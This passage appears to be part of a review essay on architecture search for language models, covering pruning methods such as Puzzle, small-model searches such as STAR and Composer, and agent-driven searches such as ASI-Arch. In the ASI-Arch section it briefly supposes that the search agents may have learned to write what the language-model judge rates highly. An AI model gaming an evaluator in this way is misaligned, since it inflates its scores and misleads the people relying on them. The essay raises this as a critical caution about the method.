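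After settling the placement, Gu and colleagues compared five published types of linear attention and picked the best overall, Gated DeltaNet. They designed an improved version by hand, JetBlock, and then searched over the sizes of its keys and values and the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). Together with the earlier search for the right layers, these steps raised the MMLU score from 52.8% to 58.1%. The layer search contributed 3.0 points, the size search 1.8, and the choice and redesign of the linear attention only 0.5. On math problems, the two searches accounted for 6.8 of the 8.4 points gained. Part of the benefit of the size search came from extra parameters, which it could add without slowing the model.

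Jet-Nemotron-2B started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the change of architecture made it 12 times as fast. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it produces 2,885 tokens per second on an H100 chip, compared with 241 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The 47-fold speedup it is known for is measured against a different model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which produces 61 tokens per second. Qwen2.5-1.5B was already four times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B-Base because its cache is a quarter the size.

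A twelvefold gain is still far larger than Puzzle's. Jet-Nemotron-2B also scored higher than its starting model on several kinds of test, including coding (59.5% against 52.0%) and finding facts in a text (74.2% against 72.4%). But it needed much more training. Gu and colleagues trained it on 50 billion tokens with the feed-forward layers frozen, then on 350 billion tokens, including extra math and code, with all the weights trainable. The total is about 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the amount for a new model under the 20-token rule. The extra data probably explains much of the improvement in scores.

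The whole training run would cost about $9,000 at the prices used above, because the model is small. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $11 million. Less than one token per parameter was enough for Nemotron-51B, but most of its layers stayed closer to the original. Gu and colleagues may not have needed all 400 billion tokens to make the new layers work, so these two cases don't show how much training a bigger change requires. But they suggest that the cost of editing a model depends heavily on how much the edit changes.

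### A reasoning model

In 2026, NVIDIA applied Puzzle to gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026, *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*). Puzzle had to handle two features that the Llama models lacked. Each feed-forward layer is a mixture of 128 experts, and half of the 36 attention layers already look at only the last 128 tokens, while the other 18 cover the whole text.

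The search could cut each layer to as few as eight experts and limit each of the 18 full attention layers to a window of 8,192 tokens. It removed a quarter of all experts, mainly from later layers, and limited eight of the full attention layers to that window. The resulting model, gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, was then trained on 84 billion tokens of the original model's answers, and afterward with reinforcement learning on math, code and general reasoning.

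On a machine with eight H100 chips, the new model produced 1.63 times as many tokens per second as the original on long texts and 1.22 times as many on short ones. The gain reached 2.82 times on a single chip, where the original often has room for only one long text at a time. However, at the medium setting for reasoning effort, the new model used 57% more tokens per request, which cancels most of the gain in speed. Measured in requests instead of tokens, the improvement was at most 1.29 times.

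The new model's average accuracy was between 101% and 108% of the original's, depending on the reasoning effort. But the new model also got reinforcement learning that the original didn't, so these averages don't show that the new architecture is better.

| Model | Starting point | Tokens of final training | Speed relative to starting point | Accuracy relative to starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
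| Nemotron-51B | Llama-3.1-70B | 45 billion | 1.8–2.2× | 98.4% |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 400 billion | 12× at 64,000 tokens | higher on several tests |
| gpt-oss-puzzle-88B | gpt-oss-120B | 84 billion, plus reinforcement learning | 1.2–1.6× per token on eight chips | 101–108% |

### Whether the scores of separate blocks add up

Puzzle estimates the damage from several changes by adding up the damage from each, and this estimate can be wrong. If two blocks do much the same job, removing either one does little harm because the other remains, but removing both could do a lot. The sum of the two scores would still be small, so removing both would look safe.

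The results for Nemotron-51B suggest that such effects were modest at that level of compression. The assembled design changed dozens of blocks, but before it was trained as a whole, it scored only 3.3 points below the original on MMLU. Choosing pieces by their scores also worked much better than choosing them at random. Bercovich and colleagues built another model from randomly chosen pieces of the same library, with the same speed limit. After 10 billion tokens of final training, this model scored 66.0%, compared with 79.7% for the selected design after the same amount of training.

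Still, the pieces aren't fully independent. In tests on the smaller Llama model, a second search trained the attention and feed-forward pieces of each block together, using only options that had done well in the first search to limit the computation. The new design scored 74.0 on a combined measure of knowledge and conversation, up from 73.1. Some of that gain may have come from searching twice rather than from training the pieces together. Beating random and greedy choices also doesn't show that the chosen design is close to the best of the 10^138 possible designs.

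A bigger weakness is that a score can miss an ability altogether. Bercovich and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the attention layers of gpt-oss-120B. The standard score measured how much each change altered the model's final internal numbers, averaged over ordinary text. The alternative measured the drop on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. They used each score to choose a design that kept 12 full attention layers and gave the other six a window of 8,192 tokens. The design chosen with the standard score got 17% on AA-LCR and the other got 37%, though they got 79.3% and 79.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

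The likely reason is that most tokens can be predicted from the text just before them, so losing long-range links barely changes an average over all tokens. The researchers caught the problem because they suspected it and had a suitable test. Even after they used that test to choose the layers, the final model scored 40.8% on AA-LCR at high reasoning effort, six points below the original. It did better than the original on RULER at 128,000 tokens, but they had also changed how the model encodes the positions of distant tokens, a change that might have helped the original too.

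### The cost of the original model

The compute counted for these searches is small because it excludes training the model they start from. In 2024, Bercovich and colleagues gave the original Llama architecture random weights and trained it on the same 10 billion tokens as their other designs. It scored 23.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Nearly everything Nemotron-51B can do therefore comes from weights that Meta had already trained.

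A company that already has a trained model has already incurred this cost. It can also reuse the same library of pieces to produce many versions for different chips, since each new search takes only seconds and only the final training has to be repeated. The objection matters more for a company that wants to know which architecture to use for its next model. Puzzle gives its best possible score, zero damage, to the original model, so the search looks for the closest copy that is cheaper to run. It can't add layers or make them wider, and its score doesn't measure whether a design would have learned more from the same training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a related point about distillation, which needs an existing teacher and so can't directly advance the best models. *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the NVIDIA methods as pruning and replacing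 blocks of trained models, and contrasts them with a search for designs to train from scratch.

PostNAS is less restricted, because it chooses designs by their test results and can add kinds of attention that the original model lacked. Gu and colleagues concede that their designs may not be the best to train from scratch, but they argue that the method is still a useful filter, since a new layer that does badly inside a trained model is unlikely to succeed in a full training run. That seems plausible for layers that resemble ordinary attention. But the frozen feed-forward layers learned their weights alongside ordinary attention, so the filter may reject a very different layer that would have done well if the whole network had trained with it from the start.

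### Speed and memory as capability

Defenders of these methods can reply that a model's speed and memory use affect what it can do on a fixed budget. A reasoning model gives better answers when it writes more first, so a faster model can use the time it saves to reason for longer. Bercovich and colleagues make this argument for gpt-oss-puzzle-88B.

The results for gpt-oss-120B give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Going from low to medium reasoning effort, the original model used 2.3 times as many tokens and its average accuracy rose by 8 points. Going from medium to high took another 4.3 times as many tokens and added 5 points. If accuracy rises steadily with each doubling of tokens between those settings, a 1.29-fold gain in requests would add about 1 to 2.5 points if spent entirely on longer reasoning, and a twofold gain would add about 2.5 to 7. The improvement is smaller when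 the model already reasons for longer.

The case is stronger for long texts, because running out of memory can make a task impossible on a given chip. At 64,000 tokens, Jet-Nemotron-2B's cache takes up 154 megabytes and Qwen2.5-1.5B's takes up 1,792, so the same memory could hold nearly 12 times as many long texts with Jet-Nemotron-2B. Jet-Nemotron-2B also scored slightly higher on average on a set of long-text tasks, at 41.1% against 39.1%. For a company that serves a model to many users, an edit like this may be worth more than a small improvement in accuracy, but the company can't learn from it how to design a larger model that nobody has trained yet.

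## The view that search can be done on small models

Some researchers argue that even a company training a new model from scratch can run an ordinary architecture search on small models, enlarge the best design, and pay for only one large training run. At 20 training tokens per parameter and the prices used earlier, a candidate with 100 million parameters costs $2.25 to train, while one with 10 billion costs $22,500.

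### Early searches over transformers

In 2019, Google researchers used an evolutionary search over encoder-decoder models to produce the Evolved Transformer. In these models, one part of the network reads a text and another writes an output, such as a translation. *LiteTransformerSearch* (Javaheripi, de Rosa and colleagues, 2022) counts this among the earliest searches of its kind and notes that it required an extremely large amount of computation.

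Primer (2021) covered a much wider space. Its search evolved the program code of a language model to find versions that trained faster. Most random programs failed to run or did badly, so the search had to start from a working transformer. One change it found was to add a small convolution inside the attention layer. The convolution mixes the numbers for each token with those of its neighbours.

Neither design replaced the standard transformer. Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues (2024) point out in *STAR* that large-scale models have stayed much alike, which they attribute partly to automated search having too few good designs to choose from.

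Hybrid models, which combine different types of layer, gave search more options. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary attention with Mamba, a state-space layer that, like linear attention, has a fixed-size memory. In a billion-parameter model reading 8,000 tokens, attention needs a 256-megabyte cache, while Mamba needs 13 megabytes. Mixing the two often works better than using either alone. Most developers have chosen the mix by hand, often with about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers.

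### Architectures as strings of numbers

Thomas and colleagues work at Liquid AI, a company that makes small language models. Their method, STAR, relies on the fact that most kinds of layer do a similar calculation:

output for token i = Σ_j T_ij(x) · x_j

Here x_j is the list of numbers that represents token j, and T_ij(x) sets how much token j contributes to the result for token i. In attention, T comes from comparing the two tokens and applying a nonlinear function, which linear attention leaves out. In a convolution, T depends on the distance between the tokens, and in a feed-forward layer it is zero unless i and j are the same token.

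STAR can therefore describe every layer in the same format, with five numbers. The first gives the type of layer. The second and third say which other layers it shares weights with, and which weights. The last two do the same for intermediate results, such as attention's keys and values. Thomas and colleagues give this example of a four-layer network:

21211–31112–21221–32112

The first and third layers are both type 2 and share some of their weights. The second and fourth are type 3 and share intermediate results, which saves memory because the network computes and stores them only once.

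The search starts with 16 such strings and trains a network from each. To choose a parent, it draws a few strings at random and takes the best. It cuts two parents at two points, swaps the pieces, and then changes each number with 10% probability. If the new string is invalid, for example because it requires two layers of different types to share weights, the program repairs it. The main searches ran for 18 generations.

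Thomas and colleagues ran separate searches for low perplexity alone, low perplexity with few parameters, and low perplexity with a small cache. When there are two goals, the algorithm favours a varied set of designs that no other design beats on both.

Each candidate had about 125 million parameters and 24 layers, counting attention and feed-forward layers separately, and was trained on 1.3 billion tokens. Training one candidate takes about one GPU-hour by the formula used earlier, so a search over roughly 300 candidates should cost well under $1,000.

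After each search, Thomas and colleagues retrained eight of the best designs on 5 billion tokens. All eight from the search for low perplexity had higher average scores on five language tests than both a modern transformer and a hand-designed hybrid. The best averaged 51.0%, the hybrid 49.5% and the transformer 48.8%.

They then enlarged one design from the cache search to 1.1 billion parameters by doubling the number of layers and widening them. After training on 40 billion tokens, it averaged 59.0% accuracy, the same as a hand-designed hybrid of that size and 1.6 points above a transformer. Its cache took 86 megabytes, compared with 136 for the hybrid and 805 for the transformer.

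Searching on even smaller networks worked less well. When Thomas and colleagues evolved a group of eight layers and stacked copies of it, they got worse results than from searching over all 24 layers. Keeping all the layers but making them a third as wide gave similar results, though fewer of the designs succeeded.

### Better measures of speed and quality

Liquid AI later dropped STAR's measures of success, perplexity and cache size. *LFM2 Technical Report* (Liquid AI, 2025) reports that they didn't reliably predict scores on real tasks or speed and memory use on actual devices. In the search for its LFM2 models, the company instead trained candidates, scored them on more than 50 internal tests, and ran each one on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop chip. It found that changing the measures mattered much more than the search algorithm or the set of designs searched.

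The resulting design is simpler than the ones STAR evolved. In LFM2-1.2B, ten of the 16 blocks use a short convolution that covers only three tokens at a time, and the other six use attention. Adding linear attention or state-space layers didn't improve quality within the same limits on speed and memory. On a newer Samsung phone, LFM2-1.2B generates 70 tokens per second after a prompt of 1,000 tokens, compared with 55 for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

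Liquid AI trained the LFM2 models on 10 to 12 trillion tokens, so the designs found by its search have been through full-length training. The largest model has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are active for each token. But the company doesn't give the size of the candidates in the search, saying only that they were big enough to show meaningful differences in quality, so it is hard to say how much compute the search saved.

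Another way to save compute is to shorten the training runs. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Flash* project, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures and found that their ranking by perplexity settled early. Spearman's rank correlation between perplexity after a short run and after a full run was 0.89. Like Kendall's tau, this measure is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

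Fu and colleagues searched over designs that combined three kinds of layer: attention, Mamba2 (a newer version of Mamba) and DeltaNet (a form of linear attention). Their evolutionary search tested ten new designs in each round and rejected any that were too slow. They then trained the winner on 100 billion tokens, alongside simpler models with the same number of blocks, which they widened or narrowed until all ran at about the same speed.

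| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched hybrid | 837 | 20.70 | 51.0% |
| DeltaNet | 852 | 20.90 | 50.4% |
| Mamba2 with feed-forward layers | 889 | 21.43 | 50.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 672 | 21.98 | 50.0% |
| Gated linear attention | 862 | 22.67 | 48.4% |
| Mamba2 | 601 | 23.14 | 48.6% |
| Attention limited to the last 512 tokens | 616 | 23.33 | 48.7% |

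The searched design had the lowest perplexity, but only 1% lower than a model that used DeltaNet throughout. Most of the differences in the table come from the choice of layer type, which Fu and colleagues had already narrowed down by training each type separately. NVIDIA's released models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, also use a new method to control the size of the weights during training, so their much larger advantages over other companies' models don't come from the search alone.

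### Composer: from a million parameters to eight billion

Acun and colleagues used far smaller models in Composer, their search framework at Meta. A standard transformer alternates attention and feed-forward layers. Composer keeps these two kinds of layer and searches only for the order and proportion in which to stack them. With 32 layers, the depth of the smallest Llama 3.2 model, there are 2^32 possible arrangements, or more than four billion. The comparison model with 8 billion parameters has 72 layers, which allow about 5 × 10^21 arrangements. Composer therefore searches networks with only six layers, which have 64 arrangements, or 16 layers, which have 65,536. It also makes the layers much narrower, so the candidates have only 0.4 to 1.1 million parameters.

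Composer chooses candidates by Bayesian optimization. It fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict the score of each untested arrangement and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tests arrangements that look likely to improve on the best one found. The 16-layer search took about 100 trials.

Such tiny networks can't learn much from ordinary text. When Acun and colleagues shrank both the model and a web-text dataset in line with scaling laws, the search found a design that was only slightly better than Llama's once enlarged. Searching with bigger candidates on a small sample of web text worked well but took more than 25 GPU-days. A third search used tiny models and computer-generated children's stories. It produced a design with 14 feed-forward layers in a row, which did worse than Llama when enlarged.

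The researchers settled on MAD, a set of artificial exercises such as recalling an item from a list, copying selected symbols and memorizing pairs. The exercises use at most 64 different symbols, so a very small network can learn them. This cut the compute needed for the search by a factor of more than eight, to around three GPU-days.

The single best candidate may owe its score partly to luck, so Composer takes a group of the best ones and picks the most common kind of layer at each position. The six-layer search ended with two attention layers followed by four feed-forward layers. The 16-layer search ended with this pattern, where A is attention and F is feed-forward:

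2A, 5F, 2A, 3F, 1A, 3F

Composer enlarges a pattern in one of two ways. Stacking repeats it: the version of the six-layer pattern with a billion parameters has four full copies and one shortened copy. Stretching makes each run of identical layers longer by the same factor and rounds up. With a factor of about 1.65, the 16-layer pattern becomes:

4A, 9F, 4A, 5F, 2A, 5F

Both methods also widen the layers to the size Llama uses. Acun and colleagues then trained the enlarged designs and the Llama architecture from scratch on the same data. The table gives average accuracy on six language tests.

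| Parameters | Llama 3.2 architecture | Stacked design | Stretched design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 55.4% | 56.0% | 56.7% |
| 1 billion | 58.0% | 60.9% | 61.1% |
| 3 billion | 59.2% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| 8 billion | 69.3% | 69.7% | 70.4% |

The gain of 2 to 2.1 points that Acun and colleagues highlight comes from a separate comparison of billion-parameter models trained on equal numbers of tokens. At 8 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, the stacked design gained 0.4 points and the stretched design gained 1.1.

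That last row is also a little puzzling. Acun and colleagues give every model in the table a compute budget of 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cover only about 8 billion tokens for the biggest model, or one per parameter. A model trained on so few tokens shouldn't score ten points above the 3-billion-parameter model, so it probably trained for longer than stated.

The new designs also save compute after training. At a billion parameters, they have nine or ten attention layers, compared with Llama's 16, which makes the cache 1.7 times smaller and generation 1.3 times faster on average.

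Some of the improvement didn't need an automatic search, though. The Sandwich Transformer, published in 2020, starts with a run of attention layers, then alternates attention and feed-forward layers, and ends with a run of feed-forward layers. With a billion parameters and the same data, it reached a loss of 2.77, the same as both Composer designs, while Llama reached 2.80. The Composer designs scored about a point higher on the language tests (60.8% against 59.9%) and need fewer attention layers. Acun and colleagues say they haven't established how well their designs handle long texts or complex reasoning, and that searching for designs with those abilities may require new artificial exercises.

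### Ranking designs without training them

The searches that use the least compute don't train their candidates at all. Javaheripi and colleagues found that, among transformers of a standard type, they could predict how candidates would rank by counting the parameters in each model's blocks. The count leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers, because a bigger table adds parameters but little computation.

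To test this, they trained more than 2,900 transformers on three text datasets. Each main comparison used 200 random designs that differed in the number of layers and in each layer's width and number of attention heads. The rank correlation between parameter count and perplexity after full training was 0.97 on Wikipedia articles and 0.99 on a larger set of news sentences. These comparisons took more than 25,000 GPU-hours, but anyone who trusts the result can now rank designs by parameter count without training them.

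The search ran for less than three hours on a laptop. It measured each candidate's speed and memory use directly on the target device and used the parameter count in place of perplexity. For one type of transformer, it found designs that matched the perplexity of a standard 16-layer model while running up to 2.5 times as fast. For another type, based on GPT-2, the speedup was at most 1.5 times.

The parameter count can't distinguish between designs of the same size, such as two networks with the same layers in a different order, and layer order is what Composer searches over. When Acun and colleagues enlarged five random arrangements to a billion parameters, the two that began with feed-forward layers did poorly at larger training budgets. The count also doesn't reflect what kind of layer the parameters are in. Among the seven NVIDIA models in the table above, the rank correlation between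 total parameters and perplexity is only about 0.54, and the biggest model came third.

A more basic problem for a company designing a large model is that parameter count always ranks the bigger model higher. It can help find the fastest design of a given size, but not one that learns more with the same number of parameters.

A trained predictor can take more into account. *LLMForge* describes a small transformer that estimates a design's loss after training from the settings of each layer. The researchers trained it on about 2,000 designs whose loss they had measured. On 411 new designs, its rank correlation with the true results was 0.75, and it put about 79% of pairs in the right order. It was less good at picking out the very best designs. To include the top 1%, or about four designs, a search would have had to keep the predictor's top 97 on average. The predictor also works only for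 the kinds of design it was trained on, so a search that adds a new kind of layer requires training more example designs first.

### The assumption these searches share

All of these methods assume that small-scale scores put the designs in the right order. For any two designs A and B:

if score_small(A) > score_small(B), then score_large(A) > score_large(B)

Searches differ widely in how far they extrapolate from small models to large ones. STAR went from 125 million parameters to about a billion, an eightfold increase. Composer's largest model is about 7,000 times the size of the networks in its 16-layer search. Fu and colleagues assume that the ranking of designs after a short training run holds after a long one, and anyone who uses Javaheripi and colleagues' method on larger models assumes that parameter count still ranks them correctly. Acun and colleagues leave open whether their way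 of enlarging a design works at tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

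## The view that AI agents can search with fewer trials

The searches described so far choose from options that people wrote down in advance, and each trial gives the program little more than a score. A human researcher skips designs that others have already found to work poorly, and she learns more from each trial. When a run goes badly, she looks at the training curve and guesses why. Large language models can now do some of this work, including reading earlier results, writing the code for a new kind of layer, running it and interpreting the outcome. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions like these.

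If agents could find a good design in 50 trials where a blind search needs 5,000, the search would cost a hundredth as much, assuming each trial costs the same. Agents also write code, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of operations.

Agents can get more from each trial by recording what they learned from it. In *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026), agents design small image networks and keep a list of hypotheses about what works, each with a confidence score that they update as results come in. The scores became better predictors as evidence built up. The search started from a design that classified 18.91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its best network reached 94.11%. That network's error rate of almost 6% is about twice that of the searches of 2017 and 2018, although the agents were looking for lightweight networks.

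### How ASI-Arch works

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with language models. They used a system called ASI-Arch to look for improvements to DeltaNet, the form of linear attention also included in NVIDIA's hybrid search.

Each turn of the loop starts when an agent called the Researcher receives one of the ten best designs so far to modify, and four of the next forty as further examples. It also receives three notes from a library of about 150 that summarize ideas from roughly 100 papers on linear attention. The program picks notes that match the weaknesses of earlier designs. The Researcher then writes its reasons for a change and the code for it in a single step, because code written separately tends to differ from the idea.

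Each proposal goes through two checks before any training. In the first, a language model compares it with the five most similar earlier proposals and rejects it if it's only a superficial variation. The second looks for faulty code, especially designs that let the network access later tokens. Such a network could copy the token it is supposed to predict, and the search would select it for its very low loss.

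A second agent, the Engineer, trains the design with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error message and repairs it. An automatic monitor stops runs that are more than twice as slow as DeltaNet or have a suspiciously low loss. The design then gets a score:

score = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement in test accuracy) + judge's rating]

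The function σ maps each improvement to a value between 0 and 1, so a big gain on one measure can't outweigh everything else. The judge is another language model, which rates the design's novelty, elegance and efficiency.

Finally, an agent called the Analyzer compares the result with those of closely related designs and writes a summary for later turns. If two designs differ in only a few components, the Analyzer can estimate how much those components matter from the difference in scores, without running another experiment.

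A language model judge therefore determines a third of the score. After about 900 experiments, σ had flattened most further improvements, so differences in score depended more on the judge's rating. Xu and colleagues intended this to encourage principled and varied designs, and they point out that the ratings kept rising. But the ratings may also have risen because the agents learned to write what the judge rates highly.

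### From 1,773 designs to five

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 |
| Final comparison | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | – |

Xu and colleagues call the 105 surviving designs (106 in the paper's first version, from July 2025) state of the art. The term means only that these designs did best in the team's own comparison at 340 million parameters, where each model was trained on about three tokens per parameter.

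The first stage had a low threshold for success, since three-quarters of all candidates beat DeltaNet. The number of state-of-the-art designs also rose almost linearly as the experiments went on. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that more computing reliably brings more discoveries, but any search with a constant success rate produces a straight line when the threshold is fixed, even one that draws designs at random.

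The project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at the price assumed earlier. Exploration took half of that, or 5.6 GPU-hours per candidate. The training formula gives only 0.11 GPU-hours per candidate. Actual use was probably higher because such small models leave most of a chip idle, and because evaluation and failed runs also take time.

By the same formula, one run in the final comparison takes 110 GPU-hours. Training all 1,773 candidates at that size would have taken about 194,000 GPU-hours, ten times as much as the whole project. The real figure could be higher, because the five finalists processed 3,400 to 4,200 tokens per second in a speed test at 1.3 billion parameters. If that was the speed of one chip, processing 15 billion tokens would take it 1,000 to 1,200 hours.

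So ASI-Arch saved at least 90% of the computing by testing small models first, as the searches in the previous section did, rather than by running few trials. By comparison, STAR trained roughly 300 candidates per search, and Composer's 16-layer search trained about 100.

### How good the finalists are

The table gives the results of the final comparison. The average covers 14 tests, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

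| Model | Average accuracy | BoolQ | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04% | 60.58% | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46% | 53.98% | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38% | 60.52% | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 52.01% | 62.11% | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 51.79% | 63.03% | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 51.61% | 62.51% | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 51.48% | 62.45% | 16.18 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 51.11% | 56.27% | 16.26 |

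The agents' best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, while Mamba2, the best human design, gained 0.34. Xu and colleagues correctly describe the first gain as nearly three times the second, but both are small. One of the five finalists scored below Mamba2, and another scored only 0.1 points above it.

A single test can move an average by that much. Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points lower than DeltaNet on BoolQ, which alone lowers its 14-test average by 0.47. AdaMultiPathGateNet also scored poorly on BoolQ, and without that test it would be level with Mamba2. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing gets 50%, and none of the models got more than about 63%. A good part of these differences may therefore be noise.

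The five final designs gained an average of 0.77 points over DeltaNet on the development tests, which had guided the search, but only 0.29 on six tests that the search hadn't used. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains aren't an artifact of overfitting. That seems fair, since Mamba2 lost 0.13 points on the new tests, but more than half of the improvement disappeared.

Perplexity is better evidence than accuracy because it averages over many tokens. All five finalists had lower perplexity than Mamba2, and the best was 7% below DeltaNet. I would trust these results more if the finalists had taken the same time and memory to train as DeltaNet, but they trained 18% to 32% more slowly and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. This is because most of them send the text through several parallel paths and add a mechanism to weigh the results. Every model trained on 15 billion tokens, but DeltaNet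 could have processed 21% to 48% more tokens in the time the finalists took, so some of their advantage may come from the extra computation.

### How far the agents left the human search space

ASI-Arch does not choose from a fixed set of operations, which Xu and colleagues present as its main difference from older architecture search. To see where its ideas came from, they had a language model sort the components of all 1,773 designs by source. The model traced 51.7% of the components to the library of human papers and 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments, and rated 10.1% as original. Among the 105 best designs, the share rated original was lower, at 6.6%, and the share from earlier experiments was higher, at 44.8%.

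These numbers depend on a language model's judgment, but the designs support the same conclusion. The best ones mostly combine gates and convolutions, which are standard parts, and rarely use the more exotic ideas that agents tried, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. Xu and colleagues think this is how an agent should behave in a specialized field. Still, the agents mostly did best with ideas people had already explored, even though they were free to try others.

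The system also drew general rules from its best designs and applied them to three other kinds of layer, at 340 million parameters. Mamba2 gained 0.35 points and HGRN2 gained 0.14. Gated linear attention gained 2.05, but it had started two points behind the other two and ended roughly level with them, so the agents may have rediscovered what Mamba2 and HGRN2 already had.

### Agents compared with other searches

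None of this shows that agents need fewer trials than a search without a language model. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program that also uses a language model to evolve code. Each had 120 attempts and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ASI-Arch's best design lowered DeltaNet's training loss by 6.4%, and OpenEvolve's lowered it by 0.9%. But 37.4% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid design, compared with 8.3% of OpenEvolve's, so ASI-Arch's best came from about 45 designs and OpenEvolve's from about ten. ASI-Arch's checks and repairs clearly reduce wasted attempts. The comparison doesn't show how either program would perform against random search, because both used a language model.

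*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) included random search. Over 27 days, two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 3,227 GPU-hours to build systems that recognize collisions in dashcam videos. Each experiment took features from a pretrained vision model and trained a small network on them. The agents chose the vision model, the type of small network, the loss function and the training settings from a space of 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings.

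Li measured the results by average precision, which is 1 when a system ranks every collision above every harmless clip. After 50 trials, the agents' best system scored 0.985. Random search, which drew combinations uniformly and trained each one, had reached 0.965. After 100 trials, the agents' best score had not changed, and random search had reached 0.975.

The agents' apparent clear win over random search is based on an unfair comparison. Li counted the agents' trials only from the last repair of the software, about 7,500 experiments into the project. By then the agents had a long record of what worked, while random search started with nothing.

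Li also shuffled the agents' 3,003 later experiments and measured how quickly a random order found good results. The shuffled experiments reached 0.988 after 50 draws and 0.994 after 500, compared with 0.990 for the agents' actual order. The agents were proposing good systems by then, but they weren't visibly improving from one trial to the next. The scale of these numbers is unclear, since Li gives 0.9245 as the best result of the entire campaign.

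The agents had mainly learned which vision model to use. All of the 100 best experiments used V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video. Li calculates that architecture explains 94% of the variation in results, or 50% when each combination of vision model and small network counts equally. But "architecture" includes the choice of vision model, and among the experiments with V-JEPA 2, the type of small network explained only 3.5% of the variation. The agents spent the first ten days on models trained on still images. A random search over the six vision models would try V-JEPA 2 about once in six draws, if it was on the list from the start.

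The agents did try one idea that was not on the list, joining the features of three vision models. Its best version ranked tenth overall.

Li's project also shows how agents can waste trials. The software ignored the chosen loss function, used the wrong method for combining video frames, and scored thousands of systems on contaminated data. Such errors affected about 8,975 of the 10,469 experiments before people found and fixed them. When experiments crashed, 52 of the agents' 64 automatic repairs worked the first time. But these bugs didn't cause crashes, so the agents kept comparing settings that had no effect.

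### Using an agent to set up an ordinary search

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) splits the work between a language model and an older search method. Its system, AgentNAS, first has Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose complete networks, up to eight at a time, and shows it the results after each round, for at most 160 trials. The model then cuts the best network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, which gives up to 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations. The evolutionary method that produced AmoebaNet searches these combinations for at most another 160 trials.

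Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, including medical signals, satellite images and fluid flow. For seven of them, the language model got no description of the task. It was told only the shapes of the inputs and outputs and how its networks would be scored, though it could examine the data. AgentNAS beat all published results on 11 of the 17 tasks. Of the seven tasks without descriptions, it won three, and the best of six conventional searches won the other four.

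The AgentNAS results support the claim that agents need fewer trials more strongly than the other results do. AgentNAS evaluated at most 320 networks per task. Its main rival, einspace, evaluated 500 when it started from a human design and 1,000 when it started from scratch. The first phase of AgentNAS alone, with at most 160 trials, beat the best published result on ten tasks.

The language model improved its networks quickly and then stopped making progress. An evolutionary search then reduced the error further on 15 of the 17 tasks. The error fell from 45.1% to 38.7% on a task with images projected onto a sphere, but only from 3.54% to 3.53% on another. According to Jeong and colleagues, a language model's proposals are nearly independent samples and don't systematically test how several choices work together. An ordinary search tests combinations well once somebody has given it a sensible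 set of options.

The main results come from one run per task, and every network had to fit on a consumer graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. The tasks also have fairly well-known kinds of solution, which may have appeared in the language model's training data. This advantage is legitimate but would probably shrink for a design that goes beyond the published literature.

### Small samples before full training

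For large models, the number of compute-heavy trials agents need matters more than the total number of trials. In *Discovered, Not Designed*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this at Meta with a 185-million-parameter language model. Full training took 97 billion tokens, or about 100 GPU-hours by the formula.

Their method, Population Evolution, runs five agent searches at once on small samples of the training text. Two searches use 2% of the text and three use 5%. A proposal has to pass several tests before it gets a full training run:

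1. It must improve accuracy by at least 2% on its own sample, relative to the original model.
2. It must gain at least 1% on two of the other four samples.
3. It must gain at least 2% on both of two larger sets, each with about 10% of the text.

The agents use the results of these tests to make later proposals, but they don't see the results of full training, because a few early successes could draw all five searches toward similar designs.

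Peng and colleagues compared Population Evolution with five direct agent searches, which fully trained every proposal. Both methods used GPT-5.5 and the same total compute. The direct searches had enough compute for only 14 proposals each, or 70 in all, and none improved the fully trained model by 1%. Population Evolution made 500 proposals on small samples and fully trained 39 of them, and 13 of those improved the model by at least 1%. Its best gain was 2.48%, compared with 0.92% for the direct searches.

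The 500 small runs took about as much computation as 19 full ones. The agents found very little with only a dozen or so trials each, and did much better when they could try a hundred low-compute variations first. This supports reducing the computation per trial more than it supports reducing the number of trials.

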